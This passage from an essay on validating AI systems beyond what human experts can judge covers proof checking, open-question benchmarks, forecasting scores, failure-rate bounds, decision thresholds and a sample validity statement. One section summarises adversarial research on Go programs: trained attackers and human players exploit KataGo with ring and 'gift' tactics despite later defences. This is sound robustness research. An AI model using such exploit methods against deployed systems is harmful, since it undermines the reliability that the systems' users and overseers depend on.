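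Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the five physicists OpenAI convened "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof of the Yang–Mills result. They could still judge whether the formal statement was the right one, which is a much smaller task. The Clay institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on November 22, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

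The delay is reasonable, because mathematicians want more from a proof than confirmation that a theorem is true. They want to learn why it is true and to use the method elsewhere. No kernel can confirm that an argument is enlightening, so most of the 17 million lines remain unjudged on this part of the requirement.

### Tests made of unsolved questions

Benchmark builders have begun to use questions that nobody has answered. This avoids the selection problem of *Humanity's Last Exam*, which could include only questions with known answers. A model also can't have memorised the answers. But the builders then need some way to recognise a right answer.

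*FrontierMath Erdős*, which Epoch AI published in September 2026, uses Lean to check proofs. In the run with a fixed budget, AI systems solved two of its 68 problems, or 3%. This is a lower bound on what the systems can do, since a larger budget might produce more proofs. The 66 failures show only that the systems did not produce an acceptable proof, not that they gave wrong answers or believed anything false.

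*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes questions that nobody could state in Lean. It consists of 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, on subjects from mathematics to history and science fiction. Language models first screen each candidate answer, for example by checking it for factual and logical errors and judging it several times. Answers that pass go to a public platform, where people with the relevant knowledge can examine them.

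The best model's answers passed the screening on 15% of the questions, and people had already confirmed that some of these answers were right. The true share of right answers could be higher or lower than 15%, because the screening can reject right answers and accept wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 25 of the 500 questions correctly, and the screening accepts 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The screening then accepts 20 right answers and about 48 wrong ones. Nearly 14% of the answers pass, but more than two-thirds of those are wrong.

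*UQ* could not measure these two acceptance rates on its own questions, because nobody knew the answers. Its screening was developed on questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, whose answer key contains many errors. Rates measured on exam questions also may not hold for questions that have gone unanswered on a website for years.

Human checkers can also choose which answers they examine. On a voluntary platform, they will probably judge a short answer to a popular question before a long answer to an obscure one. The confirmed answers therefore show that a model can solve some open questions, but dividing their number by 500 would not give the model's accuracy.

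### Waiting for the outcome

Some claims can eventually be checked without relying on anyone's judgement, for example when an election takes place or a laboratory measures what a program predicted. Validators can collect the predictions beforehand and compare them with the outcome.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability forecast was good. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been sensible. Validators therefore average scores over many forecasts. They often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

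Suppose events happen 70% of the time. A forecaster who always says 70% will have an average Brier score of 0.21, and one who always says 50% will average 0.25, where lower is better. On any single question, the second forecaster has a 30% chance of scoring better. It takes about 84 questions for the expected lead of 0.04 to reach twice its standard error, and more if the events are related, like the results of elections held on the same day.

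Those questions also take time to resolve. *ForecastBench* (Karger and colleagues, 2025) asks only about events that have not happened when the models answer. In its first published results, expert forecasters outperformed the best language model, but the models tested were from 2024, and developers had released better ones by the time the paper was in print. Paleka and colleagues published a set of questions that resolves in 2028, when probably nobody will be using the models they tested.

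A validator can test a model's forecasts without waiting for the outcomes by asking about past events and telling the model to pretend it is an earlier date. But the training data may include news of the outcomes, and the choice of questions may also reveal the answers. Suppose that in 2026 a validator collects only questions that have already been settled, and one asks whether a certain king will abdicate before 2040. It could have been settled this early only if he abdicated or died first, so even a forecaster who has never heard of the king has a large hint.

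### Blind prediction of protein structures

Biologists can check predictions of protein shapes without a long wait. Since 1994, the organisers of CASP, a competition held every two years, have collected proteins whose shapes laboratories have determined but not yet published, or will soon determine. Competitors receive each protein's sequence of building blocks and predict its three-dimensional shape. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results, so no expert has to be able to predict a shape to recognise a good prediction.

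DeepMind's announcement *AlphaFold* (2020) reports that its program AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in the 2020 CASP assessment, and 87.0 on the hardest group of proteins. CASP's organisers informally regarded a score of about 90 as competitive with experimental methods. A panel judging the same predictions by plausibility could not have settled how accurate they were, and could have penalised the program for every correct but surprising shape.

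The evidence covers only shapes that someone could measure. Many proteins have parts without a fixed shape, and others are hard to measure with the usual laboratory methods. Both rarely appear in the competition, so a high score there doesn't show how good the predictions are for them. Experiments also have errors, so when a prediction differs slightly from a measured shape, the error may be in the measurement.

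### Who chooses which predictions to test

CASP's organisers give every competitor the same proteins, but most laboratories test only what a program recommends. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*, Stokes and colleagues (2020) also tested molecules that their program ranked low. They trained the program to predict whether a molecule stops the growth of the bacterium *E. coli* and applied it to about 6,000 known compounds. Of the 99 highest-ranked molecules they tested, 51 stopped growth, compared with two of the 63 they tested from the bottom of the ranking.

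The 51 successes show that the program's recommendations were valuable, but not how many useful molecules it missed. The low-ranked group allows a rough estimate of that number. If about 3% of the untested compounds also worked, nearly 190 useful molecules would have remained undiscovered. The true number may be higher, because compounds in the middle of the ranking probably worked more often than those at the bottom. Most studies of this kind have no low-ranked group, so even this rough estimate is impossible.

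A laboratory result may also need an expert to interpret it. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that a robotic laboratory had made 41 of 58 predicted compounds. The laboratory used software to decide from X-ray measurements whether each attempt had succeeded. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the measurements and argued that the automated analysis was unreliable, that many of the products were already known in a slightly less ordered form, and that the laboratory had discovered no new material.

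Sometimes acting on a prediction makes it impossible to test. Fluri and colleagues mention programs that predict whether a suspect will commit another crime. If a court keeps a suspect in jail because of the prediction, nobody will find out whether the suspect would have committed a crime after release. A hospital has a similar problem when a program predicts that a patient will deteriorate and doctors treat the patient at once. If the patient stays well, the treatment may have worked or the warning may have been false.

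Validators can reduce the problem by choosing some test cases at random, before they see what the system predicts. A laboratory can easily add a few dozen random molecules to its next experiment, but a court cannot release suspects at random to test a program, and a hospital should not withhold treatment it believes a patient needs.

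## Does success on judged cases carry over to unjudged ones?

Choosing test cases at random gives a validator a fair sample of the cases that someone can judge or measure. Any conclusion about the other cases is an inference from this sample and assumes that similar cases turn out alike. For example, if a program recommends the right dose for a man who weighs 70 kg, most people would expect it to do the same for a man who weighs 71 kg.

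Expecting success on judged cases to carry over to unjudged ones assumes that the system treats the two kinds of case alike and that the field of use requires them to be treated similarly. A program that gives a pregnant woman the same dose as other women of her weight treats the cases alike, but the dose may harm her because pregnancy can change which treatments are acceptable.

### A condition for similar cases

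Jantke and colleagues sketch a formal condition of this kind. They use a similarity measure, written here as σ, which compares two pairs of inputs and outputs and returns a number from 0 to 1. For a chosen threshold δ, the condition is

if σ((x, y), (x′, y′)) > δ and (x, y) ∈ E_i, then (x′, y′) ∈ E_i

In words, an expert who knows one pair also knows every pair similar enough to it. They present this as a very rough idea, and it concerns what an expert knows, not what a system does. To extend a verdict to an unjudged case, a validator would need the same condition to hold for the target behaviour, with R in place of E_i.

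It is hard to find a measure that meets that condition. Suppose a program identifies birds by length, and the validator treats two lengths as similar enough if they differ by at most a tenth of an inch. If "sparrow" is acceptable for a bird of 6 inches, it is also acceptable for one of 6.1 inches, therefore for one of 6.2, and after 140 steps for one of 20 inches. To avoid this, the measure must give a low value wherever the right answer changes, even if the inputs are almost the same. But a validator who knew everywhere the right answer changes would already know much of R.

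Jantke and colleagues also consider the assumption that R consists of finitely many regions, each with a single output, and that everything between two members of a region also belongs to it. If (5 inches, "sparrow") and (7 inches, "sparrow") lie in the same region, then "sparrow" is acceptable for every length in between. They find this assumption natural for many classification tasks but drop it because their basic definitions don't need it. It would help only with unjudged cases that lie between judged ones, and the cases that experts find hardest may well lie outside that range.

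### Regions in a rule base

Knauf and colleagues also relied on regions when they chose test cases for the bird program, and they took these regions from the program's rules. They chose cases at and just beside the values where a conclusion can change. A "region of influence" is a set of inputs for which the program reaches a particular conclusion.

The tester picks a value on either side of each boundary, at a distance of half the smallest gap between any two boundary values of the same input. If the length boundaries in the rules are 2.5, 2.9 and 4 inches, the smallest gap is 0.4 inches, so the test values are 0.2 inches from each boundary. A test value beside one boundary is then never past the next.

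For a program with readable rules, this is a good way to show that it treats similar cases alike. Two lengths between the same boundaries satisfy the same conditions in the rules, so the program cannot distinguish them, but the correct answers may still differ. When the rules for a conclusion ignore an input, the method leaves that input at a normal value in the tests. If the program ignores leg colour when it identifies a duck, the tests use only one leg colour, and nobody will notice if leg colour separates two species. The experiment with the planted errors could not reveal such a gap, because the original program served as the expert and ignored the same inputs.

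A neural network also has places where its answer changes, but it has no readable rules that would show a tester where they are. The number of possible test cases also doubles with each additional two-valued input, as Knauf and colleagues note. A black-and-white picture of only 10 by 10 pixels has 100 such inputs, so it has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰.

### Three hundred successes

Validators can avoid the question of which cases are similar by drawing test cases at random from actual use. Suppose they do this until the experts have judged 300 cases, and the system is right in all of them. If f is the system's true failure rate on cases that the experts can judge, the probability of 300 successes in a row is

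(1 − f)³⁰⁰

A system with a 1% failure rate would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, chance of passing all 300 cases, and a higher failure rate would make this less likely. If the system passes them all, the validators can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. For a test without failures, this upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

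The calculation requires random sampling but no theory of how the system works. It would not apply to the 317 cases for the bird program, because the researchers chose them from the boundaries of the rules. Boundary cases are better for finding errors, but the share a program gets right is not an estimate of how often it will be right in use.

The bound also covers only the kind of case that experts can judge. Suppose these make up 80% of use. Without any assumption about the remaining 20%, the system might fail in all of them, so the bound for all use is

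0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.8%

As with the earlier bounds for missing judgements, more testing hardly lowers the bound for all use. After 3,000 successes, the bound for judged cases falls to 0.1%, but the bound for all use is still 20.1%. An assumption about the unjudged cases can lower the original 20.8%, and a stronger assumption lowers it more.

| Assumption about the unjudged 20% | Calculation | Bound for all use |
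|---|---|---|
| The bound for judged cases also holds here | 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 1% | 1.0% |
| The system fails at most 5 times as often as that bound | 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% | 1.8% |
| It fails at most 20 times as often | 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% | 4.8% |
| None | 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100% | 20.8% |

A validator who reports 1% for all use relies on the assumption in the first row. The 300 successes are not evidence for that assumption, because none of them came from unjudged cases.

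### Predicting accuracy from confidence

The system's behaviour on the unjudged cases might provide some evidence of how accurate it is on them. Many classifiers give a probability with each answer, and a classifier that is much less confident on the unjudged cases than on the judged ones is probably also less accurate on them. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) compares several ways of using confidence to estimate accuracy on unjudged cases.

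The simplest way to estimate a model's accuracy on unjudged cases is to use its average confidence on them. Another is to train two models on the same data with different random choices and use their rate of disagreement as the estimated error rate. Garg and colleagues propose a third method, based on a confidence threshold. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the judged cases. The validator finds the threshold that the model's confidence exceeds on 90% of those cases, say 0.7, and counts how many unjudged cases are also above it. If 75% are, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

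Garg and colleagues tested the methods on images and texts whose correct labels they knew but withheld. The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points, after a standard correction of the models' confidence.

| Data | Average confidence | Disagreement of two models | Threshold on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories, pictures from other collections | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
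| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, same kinds as in training | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, same kinds as in training | 16.1 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

For "new kinds", the model had learned a broad category from some of its members and then had to recognise others. For instance, it might learn "boat" from canoes and ferries and then be shown a sailing boat. The threshold method still did best, but its average error was between 7 and 18 points across the four collections of this type, compared with 0.4 to 5.8 points on most of the other data. These were image and text classifiers from 2022 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how well such methods would work for current language models. The pattern still matters for validators, because cases that no expert can judge may well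 be of a new kind.

### Why no method works for every change

Garg and colleagues also prove that every method of this type depends on an assumption about how the new cases differ from the judged ones. This is true even if the validator has unlimited judged cases and unlimited new inputs, and lacks only the right answers for those new inputs.

In an invented example, a program diagnoses flu whenever a patient has a fever. Doctors have judged 100 cases and found flu in 50. Of the patients with flu, 45 had a fever, as did 15 of those without, so the program was right about 45 patients with flu and 35 without, an accuracy of 80%. The program is then used at another clinic, where 84 of 100 patients have a fever and nobody has checked who has flu.

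Flu may be more common at this clinic but cause fever as often as before. In that case, 90% of flu patients and 30% of the others still have a fever, so 84 fevers mean that 90 patients have flu. Alternatively, fevers may be more common, with each as likely to be flu as before. At the first clinic, 75% of patients with a fever and 12.5% of those without one had flu.

| | More flu | More fevers |
|---|---|---|
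| Patients with a fever, of 100 | 84 | 84 |
| Patients with flu | 90 | 65 |
| Correct diagnoses | 81 + 7 = 88 | 63 + 14 = 77 |

The program receives the same inputs and gives the same answers in both situations, with the same confidence and the same agreement with other programs. A method that correctly estimates 88% in one situation must therefore be wrong in the other. Other explanations would give different figures. For example, if a new disease caused all the fevers and nobody at the clinic had flu, the program would be right about only 16 patients.

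The general proof follows the same reasoning. If two sets of right answers are both compatible with everything the validator knows, some classifier will have a different accuracy under each, and no method can determine which accuracy is correct. Estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is therefore as hard as finding the right answers. The methods may still work well for the changes that usually occur, but the validator needs a reason to think that the change at hand is one of them.

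### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Confidence can be badly misleading even when a system is far better than any human expert. In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and remove any group of their opponent's stones that they completely surround. KataGo, a freely available program, plays much better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it.

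Wang and colleagues' attacking program played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. It could see the output of KataGo's neural network for any position, but not the network's internal numbers. The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead. Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick with a fixed rule and trained a second attacker, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

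The second attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting well above human level. Even when KataGo searched ten million steps for each move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. It won by exploiting this one weakness, and was otherwise a poor Go player that lost to human amateurs.

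In a typical loss, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game, and it often fell only one move before the capture. Any method that used this estimate to predict results would have predicted wins in almost all of these games.

People could copy the attack. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players used ring attacks to beat several other Go programs.

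The failure was also specific to the ring. A comment in the online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* describes editing many of the misjudged positions to break the ring while leaving the group inside it surrounded. KataGo's misjudgement then disappeared. Wang and colleagues found that a few parts of KataGo's network responded very differently to two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without.

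Ordinary play had given little warning. According to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), a summary by the researchers, such positions are rare in human games, although an opponent can reliably create them. But KataGo's developer wrote in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that the weakness had first come to light in about 2020 or 2021 and that other programs shared it. Knowing about the weakness did not by itself show that a weak player could use it to win nearly every game.

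### How the defences fared

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from ring positions. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against a network from May 2023.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. For the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. For the second, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, in case the original type caused the vulnerability. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

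| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, new "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gave up two stones in a position where the rules then stopped it from recapturing. The attack did not depend on a ring, so training on rings had not prepared KataGo for it.

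The defences did make successful attacks take more compute, and searching further ahead often protected a defended program. One new attacker won 81% of games against the program from the nine rounds when that program searched 512 steps, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any attacker that stayed the same took little compute, but they could not prepare a program for attackers that adapted to its defence. They tested no network later than May 2024, so later versions of KataGo may be harder to beat.

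The ring attacks differed in the size of the ring and the arrangement of stones inside it. To people these differences are subtle, and one version is about as easy to defend against as another. The right way to play was also similar across versions, but the programs that had learned to handle one version still failed on others. A validator who extends a verdict from one case to another because they look similar to a human therefore assumes that the system treats them alike, which may be false.

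*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports on a neural network that helps correct errors in quantum computers. An attacking program succeeded 91.2% of the time before the network was retrained and 16.2% afterwards. Successful attacks at the network's main weak point fell by 96%. But a new attacker then found a weak point that the original attacker had not used.

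### When ability does carry over

Success carries over to new cases in many fields. After the first few dozen moves, most games of Go reach positions that have never occurred before, and KataGo still plays them better than people do. AlphaFold 2 did well in blind tests on proteins whose shapes had not been published. When Voorhees and colleagues had people judge documents that earlier assessors had never read, the ranking of search systems hardly changed.

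Language models that score well on one benchmark also tend to score well on others, which suggests that benchmarks partly measure a general ability. This is a good reason to expect the better of two models to remain better on somewhat different questions, but it is weaker evidence about how often either model will be right. If every model scored 30 points lower on a new set of questions, the old and new scores would still be perfectly correlated. Benchmark questions also usually have known answers, so correlations between benchmarks provide little evidence about how models perform on questions that experts cannot answer.

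Whether success carries over depends largely on who or what selects the new cases. The vision transformer played 1,000 ranked games on a public Go server, where it reached ninth place, and won two of three games against professionals. Those results were good evidence that it would do well against the next visitor to the server, but no evidence of how it would do against an opponent who had trained to beat it. Such an opponent won 78% of games. Further training had made the program stronger in ordinary play but also more vulnerable to the original ring attack.

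*When Actions Disappear* (2026) measures this difference in small games, mostly simplified forms of poker. An adversary removed some of a trained program's possible moves, and the researchers compared the effect with that of random removal. The adversary's effect was 2.2 times as large in a game with 50 states and 4.8 times as large in one with 5,531. Random testing may therefore underestimate an opponent's effect by a larger factor in larger games, although these games are all tiny compared with Go.

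Random sampling is a better guide to future performance for a program that reads X-rays than for one that screens insurance claims. People who file false claims will repeat whatever works, whereas usually no one is trying to fool the X-ray program. But a new scanner or disease can still produce X-rays of a kind that the program's tests did not include.

The ring positions also differ from the unjudged cases in a hospital, because human players could easily judge them. Nobody had tested KataGo on enough of them, and once somebody did, the result of the game showed who was right. A similar weakness in a medical program may go unnoticed for much longer if it affects cases that no doctor can assess.

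Validators can test whether success carries over to unjudged cases by hiding some of the verdicts they already have, predicting the system's score on those cases from the others, and comparing the prediction with the hidden verdicts. Hiding cases at random would make the test too easy, since the hidden cases would resemble the rest. The results of Garg and colleagues suggest hiding a whole kind of case instead, such as every patient with a particular disease.

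Validators can also group the judged cases by how many experts were sure. Suppose a system is right in 95% of the cases where all three experts were sure, 85% where two were, and 70% where only one was. The trend may not continue to cases where no expert is sure, and a chess program might even show the opposite trend. But given these figures, a validator would need a good reason to assume that the system is right in 90% of those cases.

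## What may a validator say about behaviour no expert has judged?

A hospital that pays for a validation wants to know whether its doctors may follow the system's advice, including in cases the experts could not judge. For those cases, a validator can decline to give a verdict, treat the system as unsafe until someone shows otherwise, or estimate from indirect evidence how often the system is right. The choice depends largely on how much harm a wrong answer would do and on what the doctors would do without the system.

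### Withholding a verdict

Jantke and colleagues give no verdict when none of the available experts knows enough to judge. A validity statement reports a measurement, and in these cases nobody has made one. If a thermometer goes up to 50 degrees and the mercury has reached the top, a careful technician writes "50 or more" rather than guessing 60. A guess printed beside real readings would look the same, and readers would probably trust it as much.

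Jantke and colleagues concede that their approach can only produce validity statements within the limits of human expertise, and that one might see this as its crucial limitation. They suggest experimenting with the system to get past those limits. A chess program can systematically try moves that no human has tried, and if one of them wins, people have learned something that no expert on the panel knew. They give the idea only a paragraph and warn that such experiments need careful design.

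However, a doctor who has the program's advice on an unusual infection can't withhold a decision. The doctor must either follow the advice or do something else, and usually knows less about the program than the validator does. Also, if a report gives a score of 0.90 and does not mention the unjudged cases, most readers will probably apply the 0.90 to everything the program does. A validator who withholds a verdict on some cases therefore has to state which cases the score does not cover.

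### Unsafe until shown otherwise

Safety engineers put the burden of proof on whoever wants to operate a system. On many railway lines, for example, a signal shows green only on positive evidence that the track is empty. An electric current runs through the rails of each section and holds a switch in place, which allows the signal to show green. When a train enters the section, its wheels short-circuit the current, the switch drops and the signal turns red. The signal also turns red if the battery dies, because the current stops.

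Managers reversed this burden of proof before the last flight of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, advised against it because the rubber seals would be much colder than 53 °F, the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers withdrew the advice. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later told the presidential commission on the accident that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, whereas normally they had to prove it was safe. A seal failed and seven people died. All 24 earlier flights had returned safely, but none had tested seals that cold.

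Validators can apply the same caution without knowing any right answers. Jantke and colleagues mention an approach from 1993 for cases where a person and a program work together, as in air traffic control. The validator looks for features that give the two "the ability to accommodate change without catastrophic failure", rather than trying to predict how they will perform. For example, a validator could check whether the controller can override the program in time to separate two aircraft. Jantke and colleagues describe this approach only briefly and prefer to test the person and the program together.

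Caution of this kind works best when there is a safe state to fall back on, such as a stopped train. A patient with meningitis needs treatment at once, so a doctor who ignores the program has to choose another treatment, which may be worse. The rule can also permanently ban a system from cases that no expert can judge and no outcome will ever settle, because nobody can show that the system is safe there, even if it is better than every expert.

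### A provisional probability

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that evaluation is for prediction. Anyone who calls a system "fit for purpose" predicts that it will perform acceptably in future cases. If Burden is right, a validator who approves a system for routine patients is already predicting its performance on untested cases, and estimating its performance on cases no expert has judged is a riskier prediction of the same kind.

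He also distinguishes two ways of reporting a result, one of which supports such predictions better. Suppose a robot solves 80% of the mazes in a test. That percentage depends on how many easy mazes the test contained, and it is little help in predicting whether the robot will solve a maze of a new size. If the validator reports instead that the robot reliably solves mazes up to 20 by 20, a reader can predict that it will probably solve a 15 by 15 maze and may fail at a 40 by 40 one. The validator has to know what makes a maze difficult for the robot, which Burden acknowledges takes a detailed understanding of the ability in question. He also asks what to make of a chess program that beats a world champion but loses to an amateur. Something very like this happened to KataGo in Go, so a human's idea of difficulty may be the wrong one to use.

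In the example at the end of the last section, a system's accuracy fell from 95% where all three experts were sure to 70% where only one was. A validator might extend this trend and guess that the system is right in about 55% of the cases where no expert is sure. For the test with 72 accepted answers and 20 unjudged ones, this adds about 11 right answers and gives a provisional score of 0.83.

A provisional probability is useful because others can correct it. If outcomes become known later, the validator can compare them with the 55% and do better next time, which is impossible after a refusal to answer. But another validator could look at the same evidence and say 40% or 70% without either making an obvious mistake. Because 0.83 looks as exact as any other score, the validator should always report it separately from the measured results.

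### How the cost of an error decides

Suppose that following a right answer gains one unit, following a wrong answer loses k units, and ignoring an answer changes nothing. If p is the probability that the answer is right, following it gains p − k(1 − p) on average. This is above zero only if

p > k ÷ (k + 1)

If a wrong answer costs 19 times what a right one gains, p must be greater than 19/20, or 95%.

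| Cost of a wrong answer, as a multiple of the gain from a right one | Probability needed to act |
|---|---|
| 1/100 | 1% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 19 | 95% |
| 99 | 99% |

A laboratory that uses a program to choose molecules for testing may be in the first row. A failed test takes an afternoon, while a new antibiotic could be worth far more than a hundred failed tests, so the laboratory would be foolish to ignore every suggestion that no chemist can judge. At the other end of the table, indirect evidence can hardly ever distinguish a probability of 99% from one of 95%, so a validator who works with provisional probabilities will usually recommend the same thing as one who treats unjudged behaviour as unsafe.

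The bounds on a score show when disagreement about the unjudged answers matters. The system with 72 accepted answers and 20 unjudged ones had a true score between 0.72 and 0.92. Let k be the loss from following a wrong answer divided by the gain from following a right one. A user who follows every answer gains on average if k is below about 2.6, even if all 20 unjudged answers are wrong, and loses on average if k is above 11.5, even if all 20 are right. The disagreement therefore affects the decision only if k is between those values. If k is 19, nobody should follow this system in every case, whatever they believe about the unjudged answers.

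This calculation assumes that ignoring the program costs nothing. Suppose instead that the doctor has to treat the patient and would choose rightly with probability q. The gains and losses are then the same for both choices, and following the program is better on average whenever

p − k(1 − p) > q − k(1 − q)

This simplifies to p > q, so k no longer matters. If the doctor would be right half the time and the program 60% of the time, the doctor should follow the program even if an error does 19 times as much harm as a right treatment does good. Requiring the program to be right 95% of the time here would harm patients. The validator needs good evidence that p is greater than q. A rough guess that the program is right 55% of the time is not enough to show that it beats a doctor who is right half the time.

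### What a panel can certify

Even for the judged cases, a score supports only a limited claim. Knauf and colleagues concluded in 1998 that validation can at best certify that a system is "at least as competent as some specified team of human experts". They added that one can interpret a result only in relation to those experts, their questions and how they evaluated the answers.

A high score supports even this modest claim only if the validator also scores the experts, as the MYCIN developers did. A panel that accepts 90% of the system's answers might accept 97% of its own members' answers, or only 70%.

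The limit applies to validation by panel ratings. A computer-checked proof or a laboratory measurement can support stronger conclusions, and human labels sometimes can too, under the assumptions of Xu and colleagues.

Knauf and colleagues also objected to stating validity as a single average. To improve a system, engineers need to know which part of its knowledge is wrong and how. Users need to know this too, because they may be able to avoid that part.

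### A model validity statement

The following statement is for an invented program that recommends antibiotics. It uses the running example of 100 test cases, of which experts judged 80 and accepted 72, and assumes that the experts who were sure agreed with each other on every judged case.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| System | Version 3, tested in November 2026. The statement lapses if the developers change the program. |
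| Scope | First antibiotic for adults admitted with a suspected bacterial infection. The test included no pregnant patients. |
| Panel | Three named specialists in infectious diseases, none of whom helped to build the program. |
| Questions | 60 routine and 40 rare past cases, drawn at random within each group. |
| Scoring | The specialists rated anonymous answers. A case counts as judged if at least one of them was sure. |
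| Judged share | 80 of 100 cases: 57 routine and 23 rare. |
| Result | The panel accepted 72 of the 80 answers: 55 routine and 17 rare. On the same cases, it accepted 88% of its own members' answers. |
| Known faults | Of the eight rejected answers, six were in rare cases. In five of these, the drug would have missed a likely organism. |
| Indirect checks | The 20 unjudged cases form ten related pairs. The program contradicted itself in four pairs, all of them rare cases, so at least four of the 20 answers are wrong. |
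| Bounds | 0.72 to 0.88 for the whole test, 0.92 to 0.97 for routine cases and 0.425 to 0.75 for rare cases, if the panel's verdicts are right. |
| Provisional estimate | The program may be right in about 55% of the unjudged cases. No permission in this statement relies on this figure. |
| Permitted use | Doctors may follow the advice in routine cases. In rare cases, they may read it as a suggestion, but a specialist must choose the treatment. |

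The hospital in this example judges that following wrong advice does four times as much harm as following right advice does good, so it requires at least an 80% probability that the advice is right. For routine cases, the lower bound on that probability is 92%. With only 60 cases, chance could account for some of that, but a 95% confidence interval still starts at about 82%. For rare cases, the lower bound is only 42.5%, so the hospital does not let doctors rely on the advice. If wrong advice did 19 times as much harm as right advice did good, the required probability would be 95%, and the program would not qualify for either group.

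The line on permitted use therefore combines all three approaches. It allows nothing based on unjudged cases, but it gives doctors an estimate they can use when considering a suggestion. For the judged cases, it relies on the panel. If the panel had wrongly accepted eight of the 55 routine answers, only 47 of the 60 would be known to be right, or 0.78, and the program would no longer qualify.

The statement is also useful only if a doctor can tell a rare case from a routine one before treatment starts. If an unusual infection looks like an ordinary one and the program gives bad advice as a result, the doctor will treat the case as routine and follow the advice. The hospital would have to test this separately, for example by asking doctors to sort the 100 cases into rare and routine, using only the information they have on the first day.

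The overall bounds apply only to the test's mix of cases, because rare cases make up 40% of the test and presumably a much smaller share of admissions. A hospital that wants a figure for daily practice has to weight the two groups by their shares of its admissions.

### METR's time horizons

Evaluators of AI models have written similar statements, although the cases they leave unjudged are often ones that no test has covered rather than ones that experts cannot judge. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the non-profit METR, explains how METR measures the length of task a model can complete. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying people to do it, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. METR therefore reports the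 difficulty a model can handle instead of the share of tasks it solved, which is close to what Burden recommends.

On May 8, 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, so one extra success or failure changed the success rate on those five by 20 percentage points. METR (2026) adds in a note on its modelling assumptions that no task took more than 30 hours and that fitting other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

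METR thus gave no verdict where it had too little evidence, and told readers where that range began. But the notice does not cover another limit, which is that the tasks were mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear criteria for success. METR (2026) reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. A horizon of 16 hours therefore does not mean that a model can do half of all jobs that take a person 16 hours.

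In November METR extended its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its newer evaluations, which include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report by The Information.

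The results were worse where success is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are a reason not to extend the time horizons to work that requires judgement. But a few tasks judged by one organisation's staff cannot show how large the difference is in general.

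### Three readings for one model

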